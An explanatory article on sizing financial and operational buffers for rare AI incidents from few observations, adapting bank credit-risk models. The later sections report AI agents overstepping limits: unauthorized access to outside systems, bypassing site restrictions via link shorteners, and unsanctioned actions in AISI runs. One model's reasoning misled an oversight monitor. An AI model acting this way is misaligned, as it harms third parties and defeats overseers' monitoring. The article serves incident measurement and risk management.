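# Setting Loss Buffers for Rare AI Incidents When Only a Few Have Been Observed

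## What a loss buffer is and why uncertain estimates enlarge it

A tail-loss buffer is money, or a margin of safety, that an organization holds against losses beyond the level it expects. The best-known example is bank capital, the funds that absorb losses before a bank's lenders and depositors have to. Some borrowers fail to repay every year, and the bank covers the usual losses from the interest it charges. Occasionally far more borrowers default at once, and the bank survives only if it already holds enough capital. The amount it needs depends on how bad a very rare year can be. No one has a thousand years of bank records from which to measure this, so risk managers calculate the amount from a model, and they estimate the model's inputs (how often borrowers default and what each default costs) from a limited record.

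Companies that build or run AI systems have the same problem with a much shorter record. An AI agent can break into a stranger's server or damage a customer's data. The company may want a reserve against such events, or a rule for how many extra precautions to take, even though it may have seen only three of them or none.

### Reading a buffer off a loss distribution

A hypothetical operator's systems cause an average of three incidents a year, each costing exactly $1 million. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate of λ per year, the yearly number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly n incidents is e^(−λ) λ^n / n!. For λ = 3, the possible yearly outcomes are as follows.

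```
Loss in the year    Chance
 $0m                 5.0%   #####
 $1m                14.9%   ###############
 $2m                22.4%   ######################
 $3m                22.4%   ######################  <- expected loss
 $4m                16.8%   #################
 $5m                10.1%   ##########
 $6m                 5.0%   #####
 $7m                 2.2%   ##
 $8m                 0.8%   #
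 $9m                 0.3%
 $10m                0.08%  <- 99.9% value-at-risk
 $11m or more        0.03%  <- average here is $11.3m: expected shortfall
```

The expected loss is the average over all these years, $3 million. The value-at-risk (VaR) is the amount that the year's loss will not exceed with a stated probability. At 99.9%, it is $10 million here, because the chance of losing more than $9 million is 0.11%, slightly above the 0.1% allowed, and the chance of losing more than $10 million is 0.03%. Expected shortfall, as the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) defines it in its banking rules, is the average of all potential losses exceeding the VaR, which is $11.3 million for this operator.

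Banking supervisors use the same approach. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains the reasoning behind the international capital rules for loans. Banks treat expected losses as a cost of doing business and cover them through prices and provisions. Capital covers the gap between the expected loss and the VaR, which for the invented operator is $7 million. At the 99.9% level, a bank is expected to suffer losses greater than its capital once in a thousand years on average. The Basel Committee considers it economically inefficient to hold capital against the much larger loss that would occur if every loan failed.

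Economic capital is a bank's own estimate of the capital it needs at a confidence level it chooses. The Basel Committee's *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks* (2009) reports that banks tie that level to the credit rating they want to keep, and that about 80% of the institutions in a 2007 industry survey calculated economic capital over a one-year horizon. The 99.9% confidence level is therefore a choice about how much risk of ruin to accept rather than a quantity found in data.

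VaR can leave out a large loss entirely if the loss is rare enough. Suppose an AI system has a 0.08% chance per year of causing a $100 million loss and otherwise causes none. Its 99.9% VaR is zero, because the loss is rarer than one year in a thousand. Two such systems, independent of each other, have a 0.16% chance of at least one loss, so their joint VaR is $100 million, even though buffers set separately for each would total zero. Expected shortfall avoids this problem because it averages the losses beyond the VaR. The Basel Committee notes the same failure in general terms, and says that banks mostly keep VaR anyway because senior managers find it easier to understand.

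### Bad luck and a bad estimate

Everything so far assumed that the operator knew the true incident rate. If that rate is three a year and nine incidents happen, the year was unlucky. Actuaries, who do these calculations for insurers, call this chance variation process risk. But if the operator believed the rate was three when it was really five, nine incidents would be a fairly ordinary bad year, and more such years would follow. Actuaries call the risk of this kind of error parameter risk. It comes from parameter uncertainty, which means not knowing the true values of a model's inputs because the data are limited.

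The usual shortcut is a plug-in estimate, which is calculated as if the single best value for each input were the true one. Tarashev (2009), in *Measuring portfolio credit risk correctly*, calls the result the naive VaR and contrasts it with a correct VaR that also accounts for uncertainty about the inputs. A very small example shows that the two differ.

Suppose the operator thinks the yearly rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5. These starting probabilities are its prior. The average rate is 3, which gives the plug-in buffer in the drawing, and a total of $10 million should cover losses in all but 0.03% of years. To do better, the operator calculates the distribution of yearly losses at each rate and averages the two distributions with equal weight. This gives a predictive distribution, a forecast of losses that doesn't depend on a single value of the rate. Its 99.9% VaR is $13 million.

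The expected loss is $3 million either way, so the capital held above it rises from $7 million to $10 million only because the operator does not know the rate. An operator that held only the plug-in total of $10 million would run out in 0.68% of years, about 23 times as often as the plug-in calculation implies.

Averaging the buffers instead of the distributions would give an even worse estimate. The 99.9% VaR is $5 million at rate 1 and $13 million at rate 5, and the midpoint of $9 million is even lower than the plug-in figure. Nearly all the years with extreme losses come from the rate of 5, and averaging the rates or the buffers before computing the tail discards that case.

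Now suppose a year passes without an incident. The probability of such a year is 36.8% at rate 1 and 0.67% at rate 5. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new data, multiplies each rate's prior probability by the probability of the observed outcome at that rate, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The revised probabilities form the posterior distribution, which is 98.2% for rate 1 and 1.8% for rate 5. The operator now builds its predictive distribution from the posterior instead of the prior.

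After one quiet year, the average rate has fallen to 1.07 and the probability of the high rate is only 1.8%. The plug-in VaR at the average rate is $5 million, but the correct figure, the predictive VaR, is still nearly double that, at $9 million, because 1.8% is large compared with the target of 0.1%. Something similar holds for loans. *Model Risk in Credit Portfolio Models* (Meyer, 2026) replaces each fixed input with a distribution, averages over it as above, and finds that uncertainty about the default rate has a much larger effect when that rate is small.

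The buffer comes out too large if we skip the averaging, assume the high rate, and then hold enough for the worst year in a thousand at that rate. After the quiet year, this gives $13 million when $9 million would be enough. Tarashev finds that this kind of shortcut also overshoots for loan portfolios, because an unlucky year and an unlucky estimate need not occur together. The international rules for banks contain a cruder allowance for uncertain estimates. The Basel Committee set its confidence level as high as 99.9% partly to protect against errors in the banks' own estimates. But that level is the same for a lender with thirty years of records as for one with five, whose estimates are surely less reliable.

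### Why volume cures one problem and not the other

Venter and Sahasrabuddhe (2015), in *A Note on Parameter Risk*, retell an old fable about a trader who buys eggs at 10 cents each, sells them at a dollar a dozen, and plans to make up the difference on volume. The trader loses 20 cents on every dozen, so selling more increases the loss. An insurer that underestimates the right price for a whole class of customers is in the same position.

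If the invented operator had a hundred customers, each with its own stream of incidents, it would expect 300 incidents a year instead of 3, and one customer's bad luck would tend to be offset by another's good luck. The effect on the 99.9% VaR would depend on what the operator knows about the incident rates and on whether the customers share the same rate.

| What the operator knows about the rate | 1 customer | 100 customers |
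|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 3 for every customer | 10 incidents | about 355 |
| It is 1 or 5, separately for each customer | 13 incidents | about 385 |
| It is 1 or 5, the same for all customers | 13 incidents | about 566 |

With a rate of exactly 3, the buffer shrinks from more than three times the expected number of incidents to less than 1.2 times. It shrinks almost as far when each customer has a separate unknown rate, because high and low rates offset each other across the hundred customers. When all customers share one unknown rate, the buffer stays larger because their rates are all high or all low together and can't offset each other.

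Venter and Sahasrabuddhe give the general rule in terms of the coefficient of variation, or CV, which is the standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) divided by the average. Let L be the total loss from many independent claims, and let J be an uncertain factor, averaging 1, that multiplies all of them alike. Then

CV(JL)² = CV(L)² + CV(J)² + CV(L)² × CV(J)².

As the number of claims grows, CV(L) falls towards zero, and so do the two terms that contain it. CV(J) doesn't change, so the relative spread of the total can never fall below CV(J). In the example, the shared rate is 2 above or below an average of 3, so the minimum relative spread is 2/3, or 67%. With a hundred customers, the operator's relative spread is already close to that minimum, and even a million customers would not take it below 67%.

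Venter and Sahasrabuddhe warn against the common practice of representing parameter risk by widening the distributions for the number and size of individual claims, because the extra width averages out with volume and parameter risk does not. They also warn that using the wrong form of model can be a greater source of error than all the others, and averaging over rates does not correct it. More customers provide more data for next year's estimate, but they don't correct this year's estimate, on which the current buffer depends.

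### What counts as an AI incident, and what the buffer is made of

Estimating how often AI incidents occur requires a definition of an incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* proposes that governments define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an AI hazard. Only incidents belong in a loss record, though hazards may well help predict how often incidents will occur.

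Some events are harder to classify. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of outside organizations. The models were taking part in security tests and had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. It seems fair to call that an incident. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder conduct. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. An operator that counts the wrongly submitted form will estimate a higher rate and a lower average loss than one that does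 not. Either choice can work, provided the operator makes it before looking at the totals and applies the same threshold to frequency (how often incidents happen) and severity (how much each one costs).

A safety buffer against such incidents can take two forms. One is a financial reserve, consisting of cash, capital or insurance, that pays for harm after it has happened. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warns in the filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Anthropic also discloses there a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully pay for. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that the leading AI companies fund a mutual insurer, owned by its members, that would also enforce safety standards and review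 incidents.

The other form of buffer is operational, and consists of restrictions, testing or delay beyond what the best estimate of the risk calls for. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the episodes with forms and site restrictions. The next month it delayed training its next model, which Sellers (2026) covers for insurance readers in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* For banks, the Basel Committee recommends compensating controls, such as stress tests, when a material risk is hard to measure.

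Controls can reduce the number of incidents or the damage each one does, which a loss buffer cannot. To some extent, an operator can therefore use controls in place of a larger buffer. In the example with a rate of 1 or 5, the operator needed $3 million more than the plug-in figure. Controls that prevented a quarter of all incidents, whichever rate is the true one, would bring the 99.9% VaR back from $13 million to $10 million. Preventing a fifth would not be enough. For harm that no payment can repair, such as a death, only controls help the person at risk.

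How large must a loss buffer be to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand when only zero, three or ten AI incidents have been recorded? And should an estimate based on so little data determine the buffer's size, when one cause can produce many incidents and the systems change faster than the record grows?

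## How banks compute the buffer and what an uncertain estimate adds

For loans, the calculation starts with a single borrower. In *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, Vasicek (2002) assumes that a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debts when the loan falls due. He developed the core of the model in technical notes from 1987 and 1991, and the Basel capital rules for loans are now based on it. The model has to explain why many companies sometimes default together, because banks hold capital for the years when that happens.

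### From one borrower to a whole portfolio

Vasicek splits each company's fortunes into two parts. One is a common factor Y, such as the state of the economy, which affects every borrower. The other is a private shock Z, which affects only that company. Both are random draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all the draws are independent of each other. The company's asset value, put on the same scale, is

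X = √ρ × Y + √(1−ρ) × Z

and the company defaults if X falls below a threshold c. The number ρ, called the asset correlation, lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much of each company's fate depends on Y. It is also the correlation between the asset values of any two borrowers.

The square roots make X standard normal, so the default probability p determines the threshold c through Φ(c) = p, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x. When p is 1%, c is −2.326.

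Now suppose we know what kind of year it is. A low Y pulls down every company's asset value, so a milder private shock is enough to sink it. Rearranging the default condition gives the default probability in a year with common factor Y:

p(Y) = Φ( (c − √ρ × Y) / √(1−ρ) )

With Y fixed, only the private shocks are left, and those are independent. (This is the assumption of conditional independence.) In a portfolio of many thousands of small loans they average out, and the share of loans that default is almost exactly p(Y). The only thing the bank still doesn't know is Y. To find the loss that it should exceed once in a thousand years, it sets Y to the value that a normal draw falls below once in a thousand times, which is −3.090:

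99.9% VaR = Φ( (c + 3.090 × √ρ) / √(1−ρ) )

With a default probability of 1% and a correlation of 20%, the numerator is −2.326 + 1.382 = −0.944 and the denominator is 0.894. Their ratio is −1.056, and Φ(−1.056) is 14.55%. If the bank recovers nothing from a defaulted loan, it must be able to absorb 14.55 cents for every dollar it has lent. One cent of that is the expected loss, and capital covers the other 13.55 cents.

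| Kind of year | Common factor Y | Share of loans that default |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0 | 0.5% |
| Worst in 10 | −1.28 | 2.5% |
| Worst in 100 | −2.33 | 7.5% |
| Worst in 1,000 | −3.09 | 14.55% |

The average default rate over all years is 1%, but the rate in a typical year is only about half that, because a few very bad years raise the average. Nearly all of the buffer comes from correlation. If ρ were zero, every row would show 1% and the bank would need no capital beyond its expected loss. A normal distribution fitted to the losses would badly understate the extreme ones. Vasicek calculates that at a correlation of 40%, the 99.9% loss lies 11 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.1 for a normal distribution.

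Gordy (2002), in *A Risk-Factor Model Foundation for Ratings-Based Bank Capital Rules*, proved that a bank can compute its buffer by changing only Y in far more general portfolios. The loans may differ in size, in default probability and in how much the bank loses on each. But each loan must be a tiny share of the total, and there must be only one common factor. Then the capital needed for a loan depends on that loan alone, so regulators can publish a single formula for all banks.

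Gordy uses a bank merger to show why this would no longer work with a second factor. When two banks that lend only in the United States merge, the new bank needs the sum of their capital. If one of them lends in Europe instead, and the two economies don't always rise and fall together, the merged bank needs less. The reduction depends on the mix of loans, so no loan-by-loan charge can be right. Gordy calls the single-factor assumption "empirically untenable" but accepts it, at least in the near term, because simple rules require it.

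Lumpy portfolios are easier to deal with. Vasicek adds δ(1−ρ) to the correlation, where δ is the sum of the squared portfolio shares. For 100 equal loans, δ is 0.01, the correlation rises from 20% to 20.8%, and the buffer rises from 14.55 to 15.1 cents. He also simulated an actual bank portfolio of 479 unequal loans with fourteen common factors. The single-factor curve, fitted to the simulated losses, matched their tail reasonably well. This gives some support for the shape of the curve, but it doesn't help a bank choose the right ρ in advance.

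Under the Basel rules, supervisors set ρ with a formula that runs from 24% for the safest corporate borrowers down to 12% for the riskiest, and gives about 19% at a default probability of 1%. Banks estimate the default probability and, in the advanced version of the rules, the share of each loan they would lose if the borrower defaulted. The classical model assumes that ρ is constant over time, but *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model* (2026) drops that assumption.

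### Replacing two numbers with two distributions

The 14.55 cents is a plug-in estimate, computed as if the 1% and 20% were known exactly, although both had to be estimated. Tarashev calculates what the buffer should be for an investor who knows that the model is correct but has to estimate both numbers from data.

The investor has cleaner data than any real bank. For each of ten years, the investor follows 200 identical borrowers, observing the value of each borrower's assets every month and counting the defaults at the end of the year. The asset values give an estimated correlation of 20%, and the default counts give an estimated default probability of 1%.

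How wrong could they be? Tarashev assumes that the investor uses the most precise unbiased estimates that are mathematically possible. For the correlation, with N borrowers and T months of data, the variance of such an estimate is

2(1−ρ)² × (1 + (N−1)ρ)² / (T × N × (N−1))

which gives a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points in this case. There is no such formula for the default probability, but a numerical calculation gives 0.47 percentage points. That is almost half of the estimate itself. The investor starts from a flat prior, in which every possible value is equally likely, and updates it to a posterior for each parameter. Tarashev chooses the posterior for the default probability so that the threshold c is normally distributed.

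A simulation then produces the predictive distribution:

1. Draw a candidate correlation from its posterior.
2. Estimate the default probability again from the default counts, as if that correlation were the true one.
3. Draw a candidate threshold from the posterior that belongs to this estimate, and draw a common factor Y.
4. Calculate the share of loans that default under these values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a million times, then return to step 1 for another correlation.

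The predictive VaR is the level that only 0.1% of all these simulated losses exceed. Computing one such figure took about six days on Tarashev's desktop computer.

There is a much faster way if the investor is unsure only about the default probability. The loss depends on the quantity c − √ρ × Y. If c is normal with mean μ and variance σ², this quantity is the sum of two independent normal variables, and their variances add up to ρ + σ². So the earlier formula still works after a small change:

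99.9% VaR = Φ( (μ + 3.090 × √(ρ + σ²)) / √(1−ρ) )

Uncertainty about the threshold c has the same effect as extra correlation. If the bank sets c too low, the error affects every loan at once, as a recession does. Giving c a mean of −2.31 and a variance of 0.030 reproduces Tarashev's results for 200 borrowers over ten years. This variance raises the term under the square root from 0.20 to 0.23, and the buffer from 14.55 to about 17.7 cents.

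Meyer makes nearly the same correction, and describes it as a change to the correlation that accounts for uncertain default probabilities. But Meyer keeps the average default probability at its estimated value, while in Tarashev's posterior the average is higher than the estimate, at about 1.14% by the numbers just given. It is higher because estimates become noisier as the true probability rises. A borrower with a true default probability of 1.5% is more likely to produce an estimate of 1% than a borrower at 0.5% is, so an estimate of 1% is more likely to be too low than too high. When Tarashev leaves this effect out, the buffer rises by 1.73 cents instead of 3.17.

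### Why extra years help more than extra borrowers

Uncertainty about both the default probability and the correlation raises the buffer from 14.55 to 18.48 cents, or by 27%. Uncertainty about the default probability alone would add 3.17 cents, and uncertainty about the correlation alone would add only 0.41. The combined increase of 3.93 cents is larger than the sum of these two effects, 3.58 cents.

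The remaining 0.35 cents arises because the default probability and the correlation are linked. When the correlation is high, defaults bunch together in a few bad years and many years have none. A high correlation can therefore explain a record with some defaults in most years only if the default probability is also high. As a result, the dangerous values of the two parameters tend to occur together in the posterior. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011) describes the effect of the assumed correlation on the estimated default probability as "huge" and finds no clear way to decide which correlation to assume.

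Tarashev repeated the calculation for larger and smaller data sets, keeping the two estimates at 1% and 20%. The increase over 14.55 cents was as follows.

| Length of record | 50 borrowers | 200 borrowers | 1,000 borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13.10 cents | 8.20 cents | 7.00 cents |
| 10 years | 5.85 cents | 3.93 cents | 3.22 cents |

Removing half of the years more than doubles the increase, from 3.93 to 8.20 cents, while removing three quarters of the borrowers raises it by only about half, to 5.85 cents.

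All borrowers share a single draw of the common factor each year. Adding borrowers makes that year's default rate more precise, but it doesn't add draws of the factor. In Tarashev's figures, the error in the estimated default probability has a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points when 50 borrowers are followed for twenty years. With 1,000 borrowers followed for five years, it rises to 0.57, although the second data set contains five times as many borrower-years.

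The 2,000 borrower-years in the benchmark data give about as precise an estimate of the default probability as 450 independent ones would. Meyer recommends measuring how much a bank knows by its total sample size, while admitting that this is open to debate. Going by Tarashev's numbers, that measure seems to overstate what the bank knows when defaults are correlated.

An operator of AI systems who logs a million agent runs in a single month faces the same problem. If the incident rate rises and falls with some condition that all the runs share, the operator has only one observation of that condition.

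Either estimation error or correlation can matter more. Dannenberg (2007) reports simulations in which a model with uncertain estimates and no default correlation may come closer to the real credit risk than one with correlation and no uncertainty. In Tarashev's benchmark, correlation clearly matters more. His results imply a one-in-a-thousand value of about 3.8% for the default probability, so an uncertain default probability without correlation would call for a buffer of about 3.8 cents, compared with 14.55 cents for correlation without uncertainty. Estimation error would matter more only if the record were much shorter or the correlation much weaker.

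Tarashev regards his increases as a lower bound, since real borrowers differ from each other and real estimates are less efficient. Investors also can't observe the value of a company's assets. They have to infer it from share prices or the price of insurance against default, and the errors can make the correlation look lower than it is. If 5% of the movement in the inferred asset values is noise that is unrelated from one company to the next, the increase in the buffer due to correlation alone grows from 0.41 to 1.21 cents. With 15% noise, it reaches 3.22 cents, as much as the default probability contributes.

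Estimates of the correlation are far less certain without market prices. Tarashev calculates that ten years of default counts for 200 borrowers would leave the correlation uncertain by 12.5 percentage points. Realistic correlations lie between about 5% and 45%, and a number picked at random from that range has a standard deviation of 11.5 points, so default counts alone provide almost no information about ρ. An AI operator has only incident counts, because there are no daily market prices that reflect how close a deployed system is to failing.

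### New estimates, stacked extremes and prior beliefs

If the estimated default probability rises from 1% to 5% and the data set stays the same size, the plug-in buffer rises 164%, from 14.55 to 38.44 cents. The predictive buffer rises 135%, from 18.48 to 43.37 cents. With only 50 borrowers and five years of data, the predictive buffer rises just 80%, from 27.65 to 49.81 cents.

The plug-in calculation treats each estimate as exact, so every revision has its full effect on the buffer. The predictive calculation had already given some weight to default probabilities well above 1%, so its buffer already included part of the bad news. With less data, that weight is larger and the new estimate changes the buffer less. This steadiness is useful when records are very short. A fourth incident after three raises the estimated rate by a third, and it would be odd for the buffer to jump sharply every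 time that happened.

Tarashev also measures how much the shortcut of combining two extreme values overstates the buffer. The shortcut sets the default probability at the 99.9% point of its posterior and the common factor at its one-in-a-thousand low. For 200 borrowers over ten years, with the correlation known, this adds 18.40 cents to the plug-in buffer, while the correct addition is 3.17 cents.

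In the formula, setting both the common factor and the uncertain threshold at their extremes makes the buffer too large because it amounts to adding their standard deviations. The common factor contributes √0.20, or 0.447, and the threshold contributes √0.030, or about 0.173, for a total of 0.620. Because the two are independent, we should instead add their variances and take the square root, which gives 0.480. Two independent one-in-a-thousand events coincide once in a million years, so a buffer that covers both together is larger than the worst year in a thousand requires. It may still be a defensible amount to hold, but nobody should describe it as a 99.9% figure.

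All these results assume a flat prior. Tarashev also tries priors that contain some history. The investor in this case has followed 200 borrowers for five years, knows that the correlation is 20%, and has again estimated a default probability of 1%. With a flat prior, this investor's buffer is 6.41 cents larger than the plug-in buffer.

He first assumes the borrowers are rated BB, just below investment grade. Companies with that rating from the agency Moody's defaulted at an average rate of 0.98% a year from 1990 to 2007, very close to the estimate. A prior built on that history makes the investor more certain, and the increase falls to 3.25 cents. He then assumes the borrowers have the riskier B rating. They could also have produced an estimate of 1%, since B-rated companies defaulted at an average of 1.01% a year between 2003 and 2007. But their average since 1990 was 5%, which makes those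 five years look lucky, and the increase rises to 9.15 cents.

The two cases have the same estimate and the same amount of data, yet the increase in one is nearly three times the increase in the other. A prior based on long experience can correct for a quiet period if that experience is relevant. But Tarashev's method for building these priors is rough. He suggests using the whole history for the prior and only the last few years for the estimate, which counts the recent years twice. He presents the two cases as illustrations and says a rigorous treatment would need an explicit model of how the investor learns.

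### When the size of each loss is uncertain too

As Tarashev acknowledges, Gössl's working paper *Predictions Based on Certain Uncertainties* (2005) had already taken a Bayesian approach to credit portfolios and called for including estimation noise when measuring extreme losses. Tarashev added a model simple enough to separate the sources of noise, which showed that the number of years matters more than the number of borrowers.

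His model assumes that every default costs the same. In practice, banks usually recover part of a defaulted loan, and they recover less in bad years. Baviera (2020), in *The measure of model risk in credit capital requirements*, explains why. In a recession, many failed companies' assets come onto the market at the same time, when there are few buyers, and prices collapse. The number of defaults and the loss per default therefore rise together.

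Baviera uses Moody's records for 1983 to 2019 and treats both the default threshold and the loss per default as uncertain. For companies of all ratings, the plug-in capital above expected loss is 8.66 cents per dollar. Uncertainty about the loss per default adds 5.6% to this, and uncertainty about the default threshold adds 12.2%. If both are uncertain but unrelated, capital has to rise by 18.7%. Baviera finds a correlation of 0.72 between them in the data, and including it brings the increase to 38.5%. For companies rated below investment grade, including the correlation brings the increase from 39.5% to 66.0%.

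The link between the two inputs therefore roughly doubles the increase in the first case, and I think this result is the part of the study worth keeping.

The percentages are less reliable. Baviera measures the uncertainty about each input by how much its yearly values varied over the 37 years. But default rates vary from year to year mainly because of the common factor, which the model already includes. A correlation of about 5% would be enough to produce the swings in default rates seen in the data, and the Basel formula assumes at least 12%. The calculation therefore probably counts some of the variation twice. If the years were independent, the error in a 37-year average would be about a sixth of the yearly variation.

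Shevchenko and Luo (2011), in *Dependent default and recovery*, treat the two kinds of variation separately. In their model, the common factor drives both defaults and recoveries. They estimate the model's five unknown parameters, along with the common factor's value in each past year, from Moody's data for 1982 to 2010. They use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which generates a long series of parameter values, each appearing in proportion to its posterior probability.

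The plug-in buffer is 6.57 cents per dollar and the predictive buffer is 10.26 cents, which is 56% more. Shevchenko and Luo put the effect of parameter uncertainty at only about 15% because they compare the predictive buffer with 8.88 cents, the average of the buffers calculated for each set of parameter values in the posterior. On this basis they judge the 29-year record long enough for "more or less confident use" of the model. But a bank that plugs in its best estimates would have to increase its buffer by 56% to reach the predictive one.

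Uncertainty in several inputs together tends to raise the buffer by more than the sum of their separate effects. In Meyer's example, with a default probability of 1%, a correlation of 10% and an average loss of half the loan on each default, the plug-in buffer is 3.87 cents. Allowing for uncertainty in only the default probability, the correlation or the loss per default adds 0.44, 0.38 or 0.73 cents, respectively. Allowing for uncertainty in all three adds 1.87 cents, compared with 1.55 cents for the sum of the separate effects.

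## Counting AI incidents and the activity behind them

A bank knows how many loans it has made and which of them defaulted. An AI operator has to work out the corresponding numbers for itself, and several defensible methods give very different answers. The number of incidents on record depends on how dangerous the systems are, how much people use them, and how often anyone notices and reports the harm, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026). In symbols,

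expected number of recorded incidents = r × E × q

where r is the incident rate per unit of exposure, E is the exposure, and q is the chance that an incident enters the record. If the count doubles, any of the three may have doubled, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

Mengesha and colleagues recommend writing down a precise question before counting anything. The question should specify who or what is at risk, what creates the opportunity for harm, which event counts as harm, and over what period. For Anthropic's security tests, the question might be how many evaluation runs per year in which Claude could have reached the internet led to unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems.

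### What counts as one event

Incident counts can differ depending on how runs are grouped. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 evaluation runs. Six runs were involved in incidents, but Anthropic counted three incidents because four of the runs had affected the same organization. By September, its count was four incidents and seven runs.

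In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found unsanctioned behavior by AI agents in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* treats the episode as one incident, although it involved 10 of 122 runs and 19 distinct actions, which AISI says "were not separate incidents". The gap between the number of incidents and the amount of activity can be much larger. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been writing. OpenAI calls all of this the "wiki incident".

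The choice of what to count as an incident affects the buffer even when it leaves the expected loss unchanged. Suppose an operator expects six damaging runs a year, which always come in pairs, and each pair costs $2 million. If it counts pairs, it expects three incidents a year at $2 million each, and its 99.9% VaR is $20 million. If it counts runs, it expects six a year at $1 million each. The expected loss is $6 million either way, but the VaR falls to $15 million because the operator is now treating the two runs in a pair as independent.

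Runs that contribute to the same loss should therefore count as one event. Insurers face the same problem when a policy limits the payment per event, so they write aggregation clauses that define which losses count as one event. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, suggests that AI policies specify what losses must have in common to be grouped this way.

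An operator could also group incidents by cause, which would reduce the count further. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing vendor Irregular considers the breaches disclosed by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta part of the same issue. Coarser grouping makes the events closer to independent but leaves fewer from which to estimate a rate. Anthropic's unit, roughly one incident per evaluation task that went wrong, is a reasonable compromise for a first estimate.

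### Which activity belongs in the denominator

Anthropic revised its July count after finding, in August, a set of transcripts (logs of individual runs) that its first search had missed. Claude had internet access in these runs too, and they contained a fourth incident, dating from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to security, reinforcement learning environments (in which models practice tasks during training) and logs from subagents. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

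| Activity counted | Amount | Incidents | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs in the July review | 141,006 | 3 | 21 |
| Transcripts flagged in the wider search | 9.2 million | 4 | 0.43 |
| All transcripts in the wider search | about 481 million | 4 | 0.0083 |

The apparent rate fell from about 2 in 100,000 to about 8 in a billion, even though Anthropic had found one more incident. The models had not changed, but most of the added transcripts came from activity in which this kind of incident was unlikely or impossible.

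The choice of denominator doesn't affect the forecast if next year's activity has the same size and mix. A rate of four incidents per 481 million transcripts, applied to another 481 million, predicts four more. The choice matters when the activity changes. Suppose Anthropic ran another 141,006 security evaluations of the kind it reviewed in July, under the same conditions. The July rate predicts three more incidents, while the rate per transcript from the wider search predicts about 0.001. If Anthropic instead doubled everything except its security evaluations, the rate from the wider search would predict about four more incidents, even though the doubled activity had produced none before.

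The July denominator is the right kind for planning security evaluations because it counts exposure, meaning activity in which an incident could have happened. Dividing by the larger denominator shows how common such incidents are across the company's internal use of its models. Neither gives a rate for customers, because the models in these tests had instructions to break into something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products. A rate for customers needs customer sessions in the denominator.

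The July figure also needs a correction, because the fourth incident belongs in the numerator and the missed transcripts in the denominator. The rate stays at 2.1 per 100,000 if about 47,000 transcripts were missed, and is higher if fewer were missed.

Measuring how a model behaves once it has a hard task and an open internet connection requires a much narrower denominator. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in all of its runs. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined runs. AISI counted failed attempts, so we can't compare its 21% directly with Anthropic's 2 in 100,000, but a gap that large is a good reason to distrust any rate reported without a description of its denominator. Pooling the seven models would also hide the fact that Mythos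 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs with unsanctioned action.

Runs also differ in length. Anthropic's seven each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a ten-minute run would have had far less opportunity for an incident. An operator whose agents are taking on longer tasks should probably measure exposure in hours.

A count of zero incidents is also hard to interpret without knowing how much activity was examined. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, announced that an initial scan of its evaluations found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Zero incidents in a hundred runs would be weak evidence of safety, much weaker than zero in a million.

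### How likely an incident is to be recorded

When Anthropic published its July review, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. If the company had relied on outside complaints, it would have recorded no incidents from those two cases.

Its own first search found three of the four incidents now known, or 75%, and the true share is lower if others remain undiscovered. The wider search found all four, but a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still do so about one time in twenty. The searchers also knew about these four in advance, which may have made them easier to find again.

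The most serious incidents can be the hardest to detect. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, on the three incidents from July. It would have caught two but would likely have missed the one involving Mythos 5, which concerns the company most. The model had written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, and this misled the monitor. Using a single value of q for all incidents is therefore a simplification, and here it would undercount the severe ones.

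To see how under-reporting changes a buffer, we can return to the operator whose incident rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 a year, with each incident costing $1 million. Suppose this operator records no incidents in a year. If it notices each incident independently with probability q, the number it records in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean r × q, where r is the annual incident rate. The chance of recording none is then e^(−q) at the low rate and e^(−5q) at the high rate. Bayes' theorem gives the results below, assuming that the operator eventually pays for unnoticed incidents too.

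| Chance of noticing an incident | Probability of the high rate after an empty record | 99.9% VaR |
|---|---|---|
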